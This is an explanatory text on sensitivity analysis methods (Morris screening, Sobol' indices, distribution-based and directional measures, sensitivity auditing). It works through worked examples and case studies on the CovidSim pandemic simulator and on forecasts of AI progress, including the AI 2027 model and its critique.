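The largest test of group screening comes from plant breeding. In *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI*, van Stein, Raponi and colleagues (2022) simulated 1,000 plants with 27,205 genetic markers, which are positions in the DNA where plants differ. Twenty of the markers, some of them interacting, determined the trait of interest. The team trained a neural network to predict the trait from the markers ten times, from different random starts, and screened the networks with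 Morris's method.

Changing one marker at a time along ten paths took 272,060 runs of the network. Changing blocks of 200 neighbouring markers together took 1,390 runs and gave similar results. Every major peak in μ* contained some of the twenty true markers, and the highest peaks fell where those markers were densest. But some true markers lay in regions with low μ*. The networks may never have learned the effects of these markers, in which case the screening described the networks correctly, but the networks were poor models of the plants.

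van Stein and colleagues then cut the sequence wherever the correlation between neighbouring markers dropped, which produced groups of very different sizes. Larger groups tended to get larger values, partly because moving more markers is more likely to change the output. With 11 groups, one group without any true marker still appeared to have some importance. With 38 groups, every group that stood out contained at least one.

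### How far the methods agree

The same study compared Morris's method with nine others on 24 standard test functions, using 128 to 32,768 runs and up to 64 inputs. Morris's results changed least as the number of runs varied. As van Stein and colleagues note, a method that always returned the same answer would also be perfectly stable, so stability is not evidence of accuracy.

In tests on randomly generated functions with up to 8,192 inputs, Morris's method and linear regression ranked the inputs most accurately. All of these functions were linear, though. In a linear function, every elementary effect of an input is the same, so a single path gives the exact ranking. The tests therefore show that Morris's method works with thousands of inputs in the easy case where the inputs don't interact.

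Real simulators give a better idea of how well the methods' rankings agree. In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) applied seven methods to three environmental models: Morris's method, Sobol' indices, a measure from spatial statistics, and four kinds of regression. Of the models, GR6J simulates river flow, SimplyP simulates river flow and water quality, and STICS simulates a growing crop. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones, and scaled each method's scores to add up to 1.

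| Model | Inputs | Kendall's W | Leading input | Its share, Morris | Its share, total-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR6J | 6 | 0.80 | Exchange threshold, nearly tied with exchange coefficient | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| SimplyP | 13 | 0.89 | Groundwater time constant | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| STICS | 12 | 0.83 | Warmth accumulated before grain filling | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The methods agree on the top and bottom of the ranking but differ more in the middle. All of them give most of the weight to the two exchange inputs of GR6J, and in SimplyP every method gives the same six inputs a share of 0.02 or less. In STICS, Morris's method and the Sobol' indices rank competition between plants second, while the other five methods rank the growth rate of the harvested part second.

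They also disagree about how far the top input is ahead of the others. Newman and colleagues scored Morris's method by the square root of μ*² + σ², which again measures size rather than variance. Squaring the scores before scaling them raises the top input's share from 0.27 to about 0.45 in SimplyP and from 0.28 to about 0.53 in STICS, so the mismatch is largely due to scale. Linear regression has a different fault, in that it gives the groundwater time constant and the groundwater phosphorus concentration equal weight, while the total-order index is almost four times as large for the time constant.

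The study provides little evidence about screening with few runs, because nearly every method, including Morris's, used 10,000. It also began with only 12 of the about 200 parameters in STICS, after specialists and a first round of analysis had eliminated the rest.

*Tree-based ensemble methods for sensitivity analysis of environmental models* (Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel, 2018) examines the computation required more closely, comparing Morris's μ* with two methods built on decision trees, random forests and Extra-Trees. A decision tree splits the runs in two by the value of one input, choosing a split that makes the outputs within each part more alike, and then splits the parts again. An input's importance is the total reduction in output spread from its splits, averaged over 100 trees. The tree methods can use any existing set of random runs. They can also handle inputs that switch between model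 versions, which Morris's equal steps do not suit.

They took the total-order indices as the reference, divided each method's scores by its highest score, and calculated the typical error.

| Model | Inputs | Error of μ* | Error of random forests | Error of Extra-Trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami function | 3 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Swine flu epidemic | 19 | 0.081 | 0.084 | 0.056 |
| CDICE, climate and economy | 31 | 0.149 | 0.094 | 0.035 |

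Extra-Trees came closest each time. Scale again accounts for some of the error of μ*, but not for its wrong ranking of the Ishigami function's inputs. μ* underrated the first input, probably because that input has very large effects only when the third is near the ends of its range.

On the flu model, μ* and the total-order indices gave the same seven leading inputs. But the μ* values took about 190,000 runs (9,500 paths) to stabilize, far more than the usual 10 to 50 paths. The output, the number of deaths, had a highly skewed distribution, so a few extreme runs could shift the averages. Total-order indices needed more than 150,000 runs for a stable ranking and 800,000 for the reference values, while the Extra-Trees ranking was largely stable after 10,000. The μ* test required stable values for every input, which is stricter than screening requires, but the result is still a reason not to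 trust a detailed ranking from ten paths.

Analysts often use Morris's method as a first step before an analysis that needs more runs, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes. With 500 inputs, 20 paths take 10,020 runs. If 20 inputs stand out, the analyst can calculate Sobol' indices for those 20 and treat the other 480 as a single group, which takes 23,000 more runs with 1,000 rows per table. The total of 33,020 runs is about a fifteenth of the 502,000 needed to calculate the indices for all 500 inputs separately. The group's total-order index measures how much variance the screened-out inputs cause, and a large value means that the screening missed inputs that matter.

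## What does a share of variance leave out?

Screening methods and Sobol' indices rate an input as unimportant if it adds little to the output's variance. But variance is an average over all runs, so an input that rarely affects the output can add little to it and still cause almost every disaster. A share of variance also leaves out the shape of the output's distribution and the direction of an input's effect, and it depends on the range the analyst gives each input. Other measures fill these gaps, though most need more runs or are harder to interpret.

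### Rare outcomes

Suppose a project's overrun Y, in millions of euros, depends on two independent inputs. X1 is the ordinary variation in prices, normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. X2 is uniform on [0, 1] and determines whether the project has an accident. Y is X1 + 10 if X2 exceeds 0.99, and X1 otherwise, so one project in a hundred has an accident that costs 10 million. Prices contribute a variance of 4, and accidents contribute 10² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99. X1 therefore accounts for about 80 per cent of the variance, and a planner who relies on Sobol' indices would study prices.

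Now suppose the firm goes bankrupt if Y exceeds 8. Without an accident, prices would have to rise by four standard deviations, which happens in about one project in 32,000. After an accident, X1 only has to exceed −2, which has a probability of 84 per cent. Accidents therefore precede 99.6 per cent of bankruptcies.

The simplest fix is to replace Y with a variable that is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and calculate Sobol' indices for that variable. If the event has probability p, here 0.0084, the new output has variance p(1 − p). Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, call this approach *target* sensitivity analysis.

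| Output | Index | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | First-order and total-order | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Whether Y > 8 | First-order | 0.005 | 0.84 |
| Whether Y > 8 | Total-order | 0.16 | 0.995 |

The yes-or-no output contains an interaction that Y does not, because prices hardly affect the risk of bankruptcy unless there is an accident. Applying a threshold to an output often adds interactions. In the project-cost model, Y = 2·X1 + 4·X2·X3, the overrun exceeds 2 in one run in eight. The first-order indices for that event are only 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, so interactions account for three quarters of its variance. An analyst needs the total-order indices (0.63, 0.76 and 0.76) to see which inputs matter.

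*Conditional* sensitivity analysis, as Raguet and Marrel call it, measures influence only among the runs inside the critical region. Almost all the bankrupt projects had an accident, so the size of their overruns depends almost entirely on prices (X1). An insurer who has to estimate the size of the claims should therefore study prices.

*Monte Carlo filtering* is an older form of mapping that needs no indices. Spear and Hornberger introduced it in 1980 for environmental models. The analyst compares each input's distribution in the runs that ended in the event with its distribution in the other runs. The usual measure is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which can range from 0 to 1. In the bankruptcy example, the gap is 0.99 for X2 and 0.16 for X1. The comparison also shows that X2 is dangerous above 0.99, whereas an index shows only that X2 matters.

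Filtering one input at a time can miss how inputs combine. In the project-cost model, an overrun above 2 is possible only if X2 and X3 have the same sign. Runs with such overruns contain many extreme values of both inputs, positive and negative, but neither input's distribution shows that the signs must match.

All these methods need enough runs in which the event occurs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) states that estimating a probability of 10^(−r) to within 10 per cent takes about 10^(r+2) ordinary Monte Carlo runs. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is 100 million runs before the analyst calculates any index. Engineers therefore use methods such as importance sampling, which draws more inputs from the region where failures occur and then corrects for the oversampling.

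The failing runs are also enough to estimate a first-order event index once p is known:

S_i = p/(1 − p) · Var(density of X_i among failing runs / original density of X_i)

For X2 the ratio is about 100 above 0.99 and close to zero elsewhere, which gives 0.84 again. Filtering compares nearly the same two distributions. The total-order index is harder because it requires the joint density of all the other inputs.

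Insurers often summarise the bad end of a distribution with a risk measure, a single number such as the loss that a firm exceeds once in 200 years. Tsanakas and Millossovich differentiate the risk measure with respect to changes in each input.

### The whole distribution

Other researchers avoid choosing a threshold and compare entire distributions. Emanuele Borgonovo's *delta*, which he proposed in 2007, starts with the density of the output, the smooth curve that a histogram approaches as the runs multiply. The analyst fixes input i at one value, finds the new density of the output, and takes half the area between the two curves. Delta is the average of this quantity over all the values of the input:

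δ_i = ½ · E[ ∫ |g(y) − g(y | X_i)| dy ]

It is 0 if the input doesn't affect the distribution and never exceeds 1.

Delta can detect X2 in the project-cost model, even though X2's first-order index is zero. If X2 is 0, the overrun is uniform between −2 and 2. When X2 is unknown, a quarter of the outcomes lie outside that range. Half the area between the overrun's densities in these two cases is exactly ¼.

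Estimating densities takes many runs. The *PAWN* index, named after Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener, uses cumulative distributions instead. The analyst divides the range of an input into perhaps ten intervals. For each interval, the analyst finds the largest gap between the output's cumulative distribution in that interval and its overall cumulative distribution, then reports the median, mean or maximum of the ten gaps. The index can be computed from existing Monte Carlo runs.

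Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2019), in *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index*, treated PAWN's settings as uncertain inputs. They varied the number of runs from 200 to 2,000, the number of intervals from 5 to 20, the summary statistic and the random sampling. In one test function, six inputs act through interactions and ten have no real effect. The PAWN values of the six overlapped with those of the ten by 75 to 95 per cent. When they varied the settings of the total-order index, the overlap was at most 4 per cent.

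*Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology* (Venton and Wright, 2024) reports that PAWN's developers replied that the poor results came from combinations of settings an informed user would be unlikely to choose. That may be true of the smallest samples, but with 2,500 to 4,000 runs and favourable settings, Puy and colleagues still found an overlap of 35 to 90 per cent for the same inputs.

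A measure that fixes one input at a time, such as delta or PAWN, can miss an input that affects the output only in combination with others, however many runs the analyst makes. Suppose a model returns 1 if X2 and X3 have the same sign and −1 if they do not. Knowing X2 alone leaves both outputs equally likely, so delta, PAWN and the first-order index are all zero for X2, although its total-order index is 1. Delta does detect X2 in the project-cost model, because there X2 changes the spread of the output. The analyst can detect inputs that act only in combination by fixing groups of inputs as well.

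*Kernel* measures have the same limit but need fewer runs. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two values. To compute the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), the analyst scores every pair of runs twice, once for the similarity of their values of input i and once for the similarity of their outputs. After subtracting averages from both sets of scores, the analyst multiplies them pair by pair and averages the products. A clearly positive result means that runs with similar values of input i tend to have similar outputs. *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures* (2013) tested HSIC with only 50 to 200 runs, in one case on whether an output exceeded 10. The method accepts correlated inputs, and the output can be a map if the analyst can score the similarity of two maps. The result depends on the choice of kernel and is not a share of anything.

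Small samples make most of these measures slightly positive even for inputs with no effect. Venton and Wright suggest adding a dummy input that the model ignores and using its score to gauge the size of this error. *gsaot* (2025) presents an R package that measures an input's influence by the effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. It reports an "irrelevance threshold" for the same purpose. In its example, one input scored just above the threshold, but a closer plot showed no substantial effect in any part of that input's range.

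### Variance as expected squared error

There is a good reason to prefer variance to these rivals. Suppose a planner must name a single figure for the overrun, and the loss from a wrong figure grows with the square of the error. The best figure is then the mean, and the expected loss is proportional to the variance. The first-order index is the share of that loss the planner can expect to avoid by learning the input. Delta, PAWN and HSIC have no such interpretation. Squared error is a natural choice when large misses hurt much more than small ones and overruns hurt about as much as missed savings.

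The defence also applies to the bankruptcy example. A forecaster who gives bankruptcy its true probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is the variance of the yes-or-no output. The planner can therefore keep using Sobol' indices and change only the output, to whether bankruptcy occurs.

Squared error is unsuitable when errors in one direction matter more than errors in the other. Raguet and Marrel describe work by Fort and co-workers that replaces it with other penalties. If underestimates are penalised nine times as heavily as overestimates, the best estimate of the overrun is the value it exceeds only 10 per cent of the time, and an index can measure how much of that penalty knowing an input removes. Such indices have proved hard to estimate.

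No penalty on forecast errors settles a choice between fixed options either. If the firm will build unless bankruptcy is likely, learning the value of X1 almost never changes its decision, even though X1 accounts for 80 per cent of the variance.

Measures based on the whole distribution can rank inputs differently from variance-based measures even when both are correct. Puy and colleagues discuss a model that divides one random input by another. The total-order index is 0.546 for both inputs, while an earlier analysis based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, ranked the numerator first. The developers of the PAWN index had cited this model as a case in which their index did better. But the two inputs do have equal total effects on the variance, so the choice of measure depends on which question is being asked.

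### Does the input raise or lower the output?

A manager who learns that an input causes 60 per cent of the variance still doesn't know whether to increase or decrease it. The usual remedy is to plot the output's conditional mean, E[Y | X_i], against the input, giving a curve through the slice averages of a scatterplot. In the project-cost model, this curve is a line with a slope of 2 for X1 but is flat for X2, because the output's rises and falls cancel. The flat curve wrongly suggests that X2 has no effect, a false negative that Borgonovo, Baucells and colleagues (2025) call the "flat expectation effect" in *Direction of impact for explainable risk assessment modeling*.

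They also recommend drawing individual curves. The analyst fixes the other inputs at random values, runs the model over the whole range of one input, and repeats this for perhaps 30 settings. The average of many such curves is a *partial dependence* curve, which equals the conditional mean if the inputs are independent. For X2, the individual curves are lines with slopes between −4 and 4. Half of them rise and half fall, so the direction of X2's effect depends on the other inputs.

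Borgonovo and colleagues also prove that if the output always rises with an input, the partial dependence curve rises too, even when inputs are correlated. A conditional mean isn't guaranteed to rise, because it includes the effects of other inputs that tend to change at the same time. A rise in either average doesn't prove that the output rises in every setting. When inputs are correlated, computing individual curves may also require running the model on combinations that never occur.

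Borgonovo and colleagues applied the plots to a model of the first COVID-19 wave in Lombardy, using 1,000 simulations. Every individual curve for the quarantine rate fell, so faster quarantine reduced infections in all the settings they plotted. Delaying the intervention by seven days raised the expected number of infections by about 250 per cent. The analysis took only 20 minutes because the simulator is fast. Someone still has to inspect a plot for each input, so Borgonovo and colleagues plotted only the six most important of about 900 inputs to a NASA model.

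Two recent measures condense the individual curves, or the changes behind them, into numbers:

- Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, average the standard deviations of the curves. In the project-cost model this gives 1.15 for each of the three inputs, whereas the standard deviation of the averaged curve is 0 for X2 and X3. The score again has no sign, so they add a correlation measure to show whether interactions change the form of the effect.
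- *Beyond Global Importance* (2026) measures how much the importance of the inputs changes from one part of an input's range to another. In the project-cost model, X1 causes all the remaining variance if X2 is 0, but only a fifth of it if X2 is 1.

### Who sets the ranges?

In the Lombardy study, the quarantine rate had the strongest effect, ahead of the infection rate. But the study varied the quarantine rate by 30 per cent either way and the infection rate by only 10 per cent. The ranking depends partly on those ranges, and the published result doesn't show how much.

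In the project-cost model, if X1 ranges over [−2, 2] instead of [−1, 1], the variance of the term 2·X1 rises fourfold, from 4/3 to 16/3, while the interaction still contributes 16/9. The share of X1 rises from 3/7 to 3/4 and the total-order indices of X2 and X3 fall from 4/7 to 1/4, so X1 now ranks above them. Widening the range of X1 by about 16 per cent is enough to reverse the ranking. Halving the range of X2 has the same effect on the indices as doubling the range of X1, and cuts the total-order index of X3 to 1/4 although nothing about X3 has changed.

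The right range for an input depends on the question. Venton and Wright give the example of a tensile test model that works for materials from nylon, with a stiffness of about 3 gigapascals, to tungsten carbide, at about 600. To learn how the model behaves for any material, an analyst should use the whole range. A laboratory about to test one batch of steel should use the much narrower distribution for that batch, and may well find that a different input matters most. An analyst who draws values evenly between two limits is assuming a uniform distribution, even without stating it.

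Interests can also affect the ranges. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) describes modellers who understate uncertainty to make a prediction look precise, and opponents of a regulator who overstate it to discredit an assessment. It also reports that in some nutrition models, analysts reduced the uncertainty assigned to what people eat and so played down the uncertainty of the result.

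*Sensitivity auditing* checks such choices in models that inform public decisions. *What do I make of your Latinorum* (2012) set out its original rules and called for people outside the modelling team, including those with a stake in the decision, to take part. The current checklist has seven rules, the last of which is to do a thorough global sensitivity analysis. The others include looking for unstated assumptions, asking whether anyone has inflated or compressed the uncertainty, checking that outsiders can examine the model, and asking whether the analysis addresses the right problem.

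Lo Piano and colleagues apply the checklist to PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. The published margins of error cover only the statistical error of the scores, not the effect of excluding some pupils, such as recent immigrants. In earlier rounds, some countries excluded more than the 5 per cent that the test's designers allowed. A full analysis might show that a country's rank could lie between fifth and twentieth.

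An audit takes time, relies on judgement, and does not produce a correct range. The analyst can make the argument more concrete by reporting how far a range would have to move before the ranking changed. For the project-cost model, the planners would then have to decide whether they know the limits of X1 to within 16 per cent.

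## What has the analysis shown about real simulation models?

Unlike the project-cost model, a real simulator has no known answers to check against unless data on the events it simulates later become available. Such data now exist for CovidSim, a pandemic simulator that the British government relied on in 2020. They do not yet exist for recent forecasts of AI progress, but the developers and critics of those forecasts have argued in detail about which inputs most affect the results.

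### CovidSim: from 940 inputs to 19

CovidSim simulates individual people in an epidemic. A team at Imperial College London adapted it from an earlier model for planning against pandemic influenza. The program places people according to population density, and they can infect one another at home, school, university or work. The user can switch on measures such as isolating known cases, quarantining their households, closing schools and universities, or asking everyone to keep their distance. In March 2020 the team published its forecasts as "Report 9", which helped move the UK government from a policy of herd immunity towards suppressing the virus.

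Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, varied CovidSim's inputs, without changing the program, to see how uncertain its forecast of deaths was. They counted 940 inputs, treating each number in a list as a separate input. Many, such as the vaccination settings, had no effect on the COVID-19 runs of the time.

They cut the list in two stages, first choosing 60 inputs that seemed worth varying, with advice from CovidSim's developers. They then sorted these inputs into three groups, for control measures, the disease itself and geography, and ran exploratory analyses on them. The sampling algorithm added runs only for inputs that noticeably changed the output. The final analysis included the 19 inputs that the algorithm selected at least once.

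Expert judgement therefore removed about 880 inputs without any model runs, and the algorithm removed 41. If each exploratory analysis kept the other groups at their default values, it could also have missed an input that matters only in combination with one from another group. The alternative was to vary all 940 inputs, which Edeling and colleagues say their method could not have handled.

The 19 inputs had independent uniform distributions, with limits taken from data or experts. The final analysis used 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios, instead of the 21,000 that the standard design with 1,000 rows per table would have needed. Both scenarios combined all the measures listed above, but they differed in the reproduction number (the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune) and in the weekly number of new intensive-care cases at which distancing and closures switched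 on and off.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive-care cases that switch measures on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Variance from the three leading inputs, each alone | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance from all 19 inputs, each alone | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Variance from interactions | about 20% | about 10% |
| Relative uncertainty of output compared with inputs | 3 times | 2 times |

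The same three inputs had the most influence in both scenarios. The latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, had the most effect at the very start, when a longer delay slows the early growth. After that, the most influential inputs were the assumed effect of social distancing on contacts and the delay before cases went into isolation. Inputs describing geography had little effect. Better data on how people behave under restrictions would therefore narrow the forecast more than better geographic data.

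The other 16 inputs cannot all be ignored, because in scenario 1 they accounted for nearly 30 per cent of the variance on their own, plus any variance from interactions involving them. A version of CovidSim with only three uncertain inputs would make the forecast look much more certain than the 19-input version.

The last row of the table compares *coefficients of variation*, which are standard deviations divided by means. If the inputs had an average coefficient of 20 per cent, the predicted deaths in scenario 1 would have a coefficient of about 60 per cent. Such amplification can occur in correct code, because an epidemic model multiplies many quantities together. For example, the product of nine independent inputs, each with a coefficient of 10 per cent, has a coefficient of about 31 per cent.

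### A sound ranking for a model that missed the data

For scenario 1, Report 9 had forecast 8,700 deaths. The average over the input distributions was almost twice as high, and the upper tail reached five or six times the original figure. In scenario 2, a single run with the original inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with some other plausible inputs reached that number in under 200 days.

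Even these wide ranges did not fit the actual deaths. Scenario 1 clearly predicted too few deaths. Scenario 2, which used the Report 9 settings with the highest mortality, came closer but still fitted badly. In both, the simulated epidemic started too slowly, so the real one had probably begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. Edeling and colleagues also tried intensive-care thresholds estimated from data and got similar results.

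The CovidSim study distinguishes three sources of uncertainty. *Parametric* uncertainty concerns the values of the inputs. *Structural* uncertainty concerns whether the equations and rules are right, for example whether the program omits some way in which the disease spreads. *Scenario* uncertainty concerns the conditions of the run, which here include the reproduction number, the starting point and the measures in force. The Sobol' indices for CovidSim divide up only the parametric uncertainty, because the model's structure and the scenario stayed fixed within each analysis. The reproduction number therefore has no index, although changing it along with the thresholds altered the forecast drastically.

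The project-cost model shows why a ranking can be correct despite such an error. Suppose the planners forgot a tax that adds 20 to every project's cost. The formula gives overruns between −6 and 6, so every real overrun would fall outside the forecast range. But adding a constant doesn't change the indices, so the ranking would still be correct and useful for deciding what to study.

The ranking is less reliable if the omission interacts with the inputs. If the tax multiplied X1 instead, X1's real share would differ from its share in the model. An epidemic that starts earlier than assumed could have this kind of effect, because more people would already be infected when the restrictions began. The ranking of CovidSim's inputs held up across two scenarios, which is encouraging, but the share of the three leading inputs was half in one and two thirds in the other.

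An analyst can include some of this uncertainty in the analysis. Edeling and colleagues acknowledge that they could have treated the scenario settings, which are also numbers, as further inputs. They kept them separate because Report 9 had presented its results that way. Structural uncertainty is harder to include. An analyst can add an input that switches between versions of the program, but the variance then reflects only the versions that somebody has written.

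Report 9 mainly argued that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. It did not claim to predict the number of deaths over the following months. The sensitivity analysis gives no reason to doubt the report's main argument, but it does show that a single number of deaths should not have been presented on its own, especially where a decision depended on a threshold such as the number of intensive-care beds.

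### A forecast with six inputs

Nobody can yet check forecasts of AI progress against the outcome, so their users depend more on knowing what drives them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies Sobol' indices to a model of whether AI research could speed itself up. In a *software-driven intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve AI research, which produces better systems, and progress keeps accelerating even with the same number of chips and human researchers.

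In the model, this requires two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans hold up everything else. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow. An explosion happens if both of these ratios are greater than 1:

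efficiency returns = E / R

capability returns = k·s·H / ((1 − σ)·R)

The table below describes the six inputs and gives the first-order index of each. The growth rates E, R and H are logarithmic, so a rate of 0.92 means growth by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, every year. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

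| Input | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.45 |
| R, growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 0.11 |
| k, how fast long tasks become rarer | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 0.02 |
| σ, how easily one research task can replace another | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 0.02 |
| s, share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.01 |
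| H, growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0.00 |

At the baseline, the efficiency returns are 1.07, close to the threshold, and the capability returns are 3.45, well above it. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs. The efficiency condition held in 56 per cent of them, the capability condition in 85 per cent and both in 49 per cent. He warns that the last figure is the share of draws from distributions he chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion.

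### What the 45 and 24 per cent measure

The output is a yes-or-no variable, like bankruptcy in the earlier example, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of draws that produce an explosion. With p = 0.49 the variance is about 0.25, the maximum for a yes-or-no output, because an even chance is the hardest to forecast. At p = 0.1 it would be 0.09.

The index of 0.45 for efficiency means that learning E would cut this variance from 0.25 to about 0.14 on average. The forecast probability of an explosion would typically move about 34 percentage points up or down from 49 per cent, since 0.34² is about 45 per cent of 0.25. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency, 0 per cent end in an explosion, compared with 85 per cent among the fastest fifth. This is because E is below about 0.66 in the slowest fifth, while R never falls below 0.64, so the efficiency returns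 almost never reach 1.

Tadepalli also reports that learning the other five inputs together would resolve 24 per cent of the uncertainty, which is their first-order index as a group. Their separate indices add up to only 0.16, so interactions within the group account for the other 0.08.

The published variance shares are 0.45 for efficiency alone and 0.24 for the other five inputs as a group. The shares of all terms sum to 1, so the remaining 0.31 must come from interactions between efficiency and at least one other input. The total-order index, which includes these interactions, is therefore 0.45 + 0.31 = 0.76 for efficiency and 0.24 + 0.31 = 0.55 for the other five as a group. Learning efficiency exactly would resolve more uncertainty than learning the other five inputs combined, but on average it would still leave 55% of the variance.

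Much of the remainder involves the growth of research staff. E and R together determine whether the efficiency condition holds, and there is no explosion when it fails. The condition holds in about 56 per cent of draws, and an explosion follows in about 87.5 per cent of those. The average variance that remains once both inputs are known is therefore at most 0.56 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.06, which is a quarter of the original 0.25. Together the two inputs account for about three quarters of the uncertainty, compared with 0.56 for the sum of their separate indices.

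This affects which data to collect. Tadepalli concludes that better measurements of efficiency in the most advanced AI systems would help the most, and these figures support that if only one input can be measured. Research staff growth (R) looks unimportant by itself, with an index of 0.11, but once E is known, learning R would remove about another 30 per cent of the original variance.

But headcounts alone might not supply that knowledge. The upper limit of R comes from counting both staff and the computing power used for experiments as research inputs. Part of the range therefore reflects disagreement about what the model should include, which counting staff can't settle.

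The remaining four inputs are candidates for fixing at their baselines, since none has an index above 0.02. Fixing all four would make the capability condition hold in every draw and raise the share of explosions from 49 to 56 per cent. Whether that change is acceptable depends on the purpose. The growth of the time horizon is probably safe to fix, since its index is 0.00 and its range is narrow. Only a total-order index could confirm this, and Tadepalli publishes only first-order indices for single inputs.

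The distribution of E is also somewhat doubtful. It pools four estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 per year, by averaging their values and their margins of error. The result has a 95 per cent interval of 0.42 to 2.02 and makes a value as low as 0.09 practically impossible, although one of the four sources reports that value. A distribution that better reflected the disagreement between sources would probably give efficiency an even larger share, strengthening the case for measuring it.

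Tadepalli draws the inputs independently, arguing that they come from unrelated data. But E and s both partly measure progress in algorithms, so evidence of faster progress would raise the estimates of both. The dependence probably matters little here because s has such a small sensitivity index.

The 45 per cent does not account for what the equations leave out. The model omits the computing power needed to run experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It treats an AI system that chooses research directions better than the best humans only as more efficient, and it assumes that some tasks always need humans. The result also depends on the range chosen for σ. One published estimate of a related quantity is 2.58, far above the range's upper limit of 0.83. If σ were 1 or more, tasks could easily replace one another, the capability condition would always hold,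 and the share of explosions would again be 56 per cent.

### When the equations decide which inputs matter

Forecasters had tested their models' inputs before. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* came with 10,000 Monte Carlo samples and what its developers called a "superficial sensitivity analysis". They also reran the simulation with a more aggressive distribution for the computing power required to automate all productive tasks, a simple test of how much the result depends on the chosen range.

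The best-known dispute concerns a model that accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. One version of the model extrapolated the time horizon to the point where AI systems would outdo the best human programmers. The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code.

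The critique adds up the doubling times. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value and whatever horizon the forecaster requires.

The effect is easiest to see by comparing the two curves. Lifland's threshold was a horizon of ten years, or about 20,000 working hours. Leaving aside any further speed-up from AI's own contribution to research, which the model added separately, the waiting times are:

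| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter | Wait if all doublings take 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52 | 45 months | 234 months |

Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of sixty billion delays the result by eight months on the shrinking-doubling curve and by more than thirteen years on the other curve. One reader made this change in the published code and found that the most likely date was still in 2026. A sensitivity analysis of runs on the shrinking-doubling curve would give the starting horizon a very small share of the variance. That small share would result from the choice of curve rather than from any fact about AI, so it would not show that the starting horizon needs no careful measurement.

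The original model also kept the figure of 10 per cent fixed. A fixed input contributes no variance, so a variance-based analysis could not have revealed its influence, although titotal found it to be one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland gave it a distribution in a later version.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They defended the accelerating curve by arguing that AI systems will eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length, so the horizon has to become infinite at some point. They conceded that their formula was fairly arbitrary. They also argued that nobody has the data to validate every part of such a model, and that leaving out the parts without data would ignore factors that matter. Their updated version still gave a roughly 25 to 40 per cent chance that AI systems of this kind would arrive by the end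 of 2027.

The argument about infinity supports some acceleration eventually, but not a rate of 10 per cent or a start in 2025, and the date depends on both. On this point titotal's objection seems to hold, even if one shares the modellers' general expectations.

In December 2025 Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues published a replacement, the AI Futures Model. With middle values for all the inputs, it put the arrival of superhuman programming in December 2031, where the old model with the accelerating curve had put it in January 2027. They explained the difference of about five years as follows:

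- New estimates of the inputs added about one year.
- A weaker effect of AI assistance on research before full automation added about two years. The old model had overlooked diminishing returns to research and contained an error in how it estimated the speed-up in the years between.
- Slower assumed growth in computing power and staff added about one year.
- Counting the computing power that experiments need added about one year.

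About three of the five years therefore came from changes to the equations, and only one from the kind of input that a sensitivity analysis usually varies. The modellers say that these improvements changed their forecasts more than new evidence about AI did. A Monte Carlo simulation of the old model could not have shown the effect of changing the equations, because every run used the same ones.

### Thirty-three inputs or eight?

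The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, many of them set by judgement. Its developers ran a basic sensitivity analysis, found that a few inputs mattered far more than the rest, and made the five most influential into the main sliders on the model's website. The predicted date at which AI takes over all coding is very sensitive to the current doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon that full automation requires, and how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. The model's predictions for the years after that date depend heavily on how quickly AI systems improve at choosing research directions and experiments.

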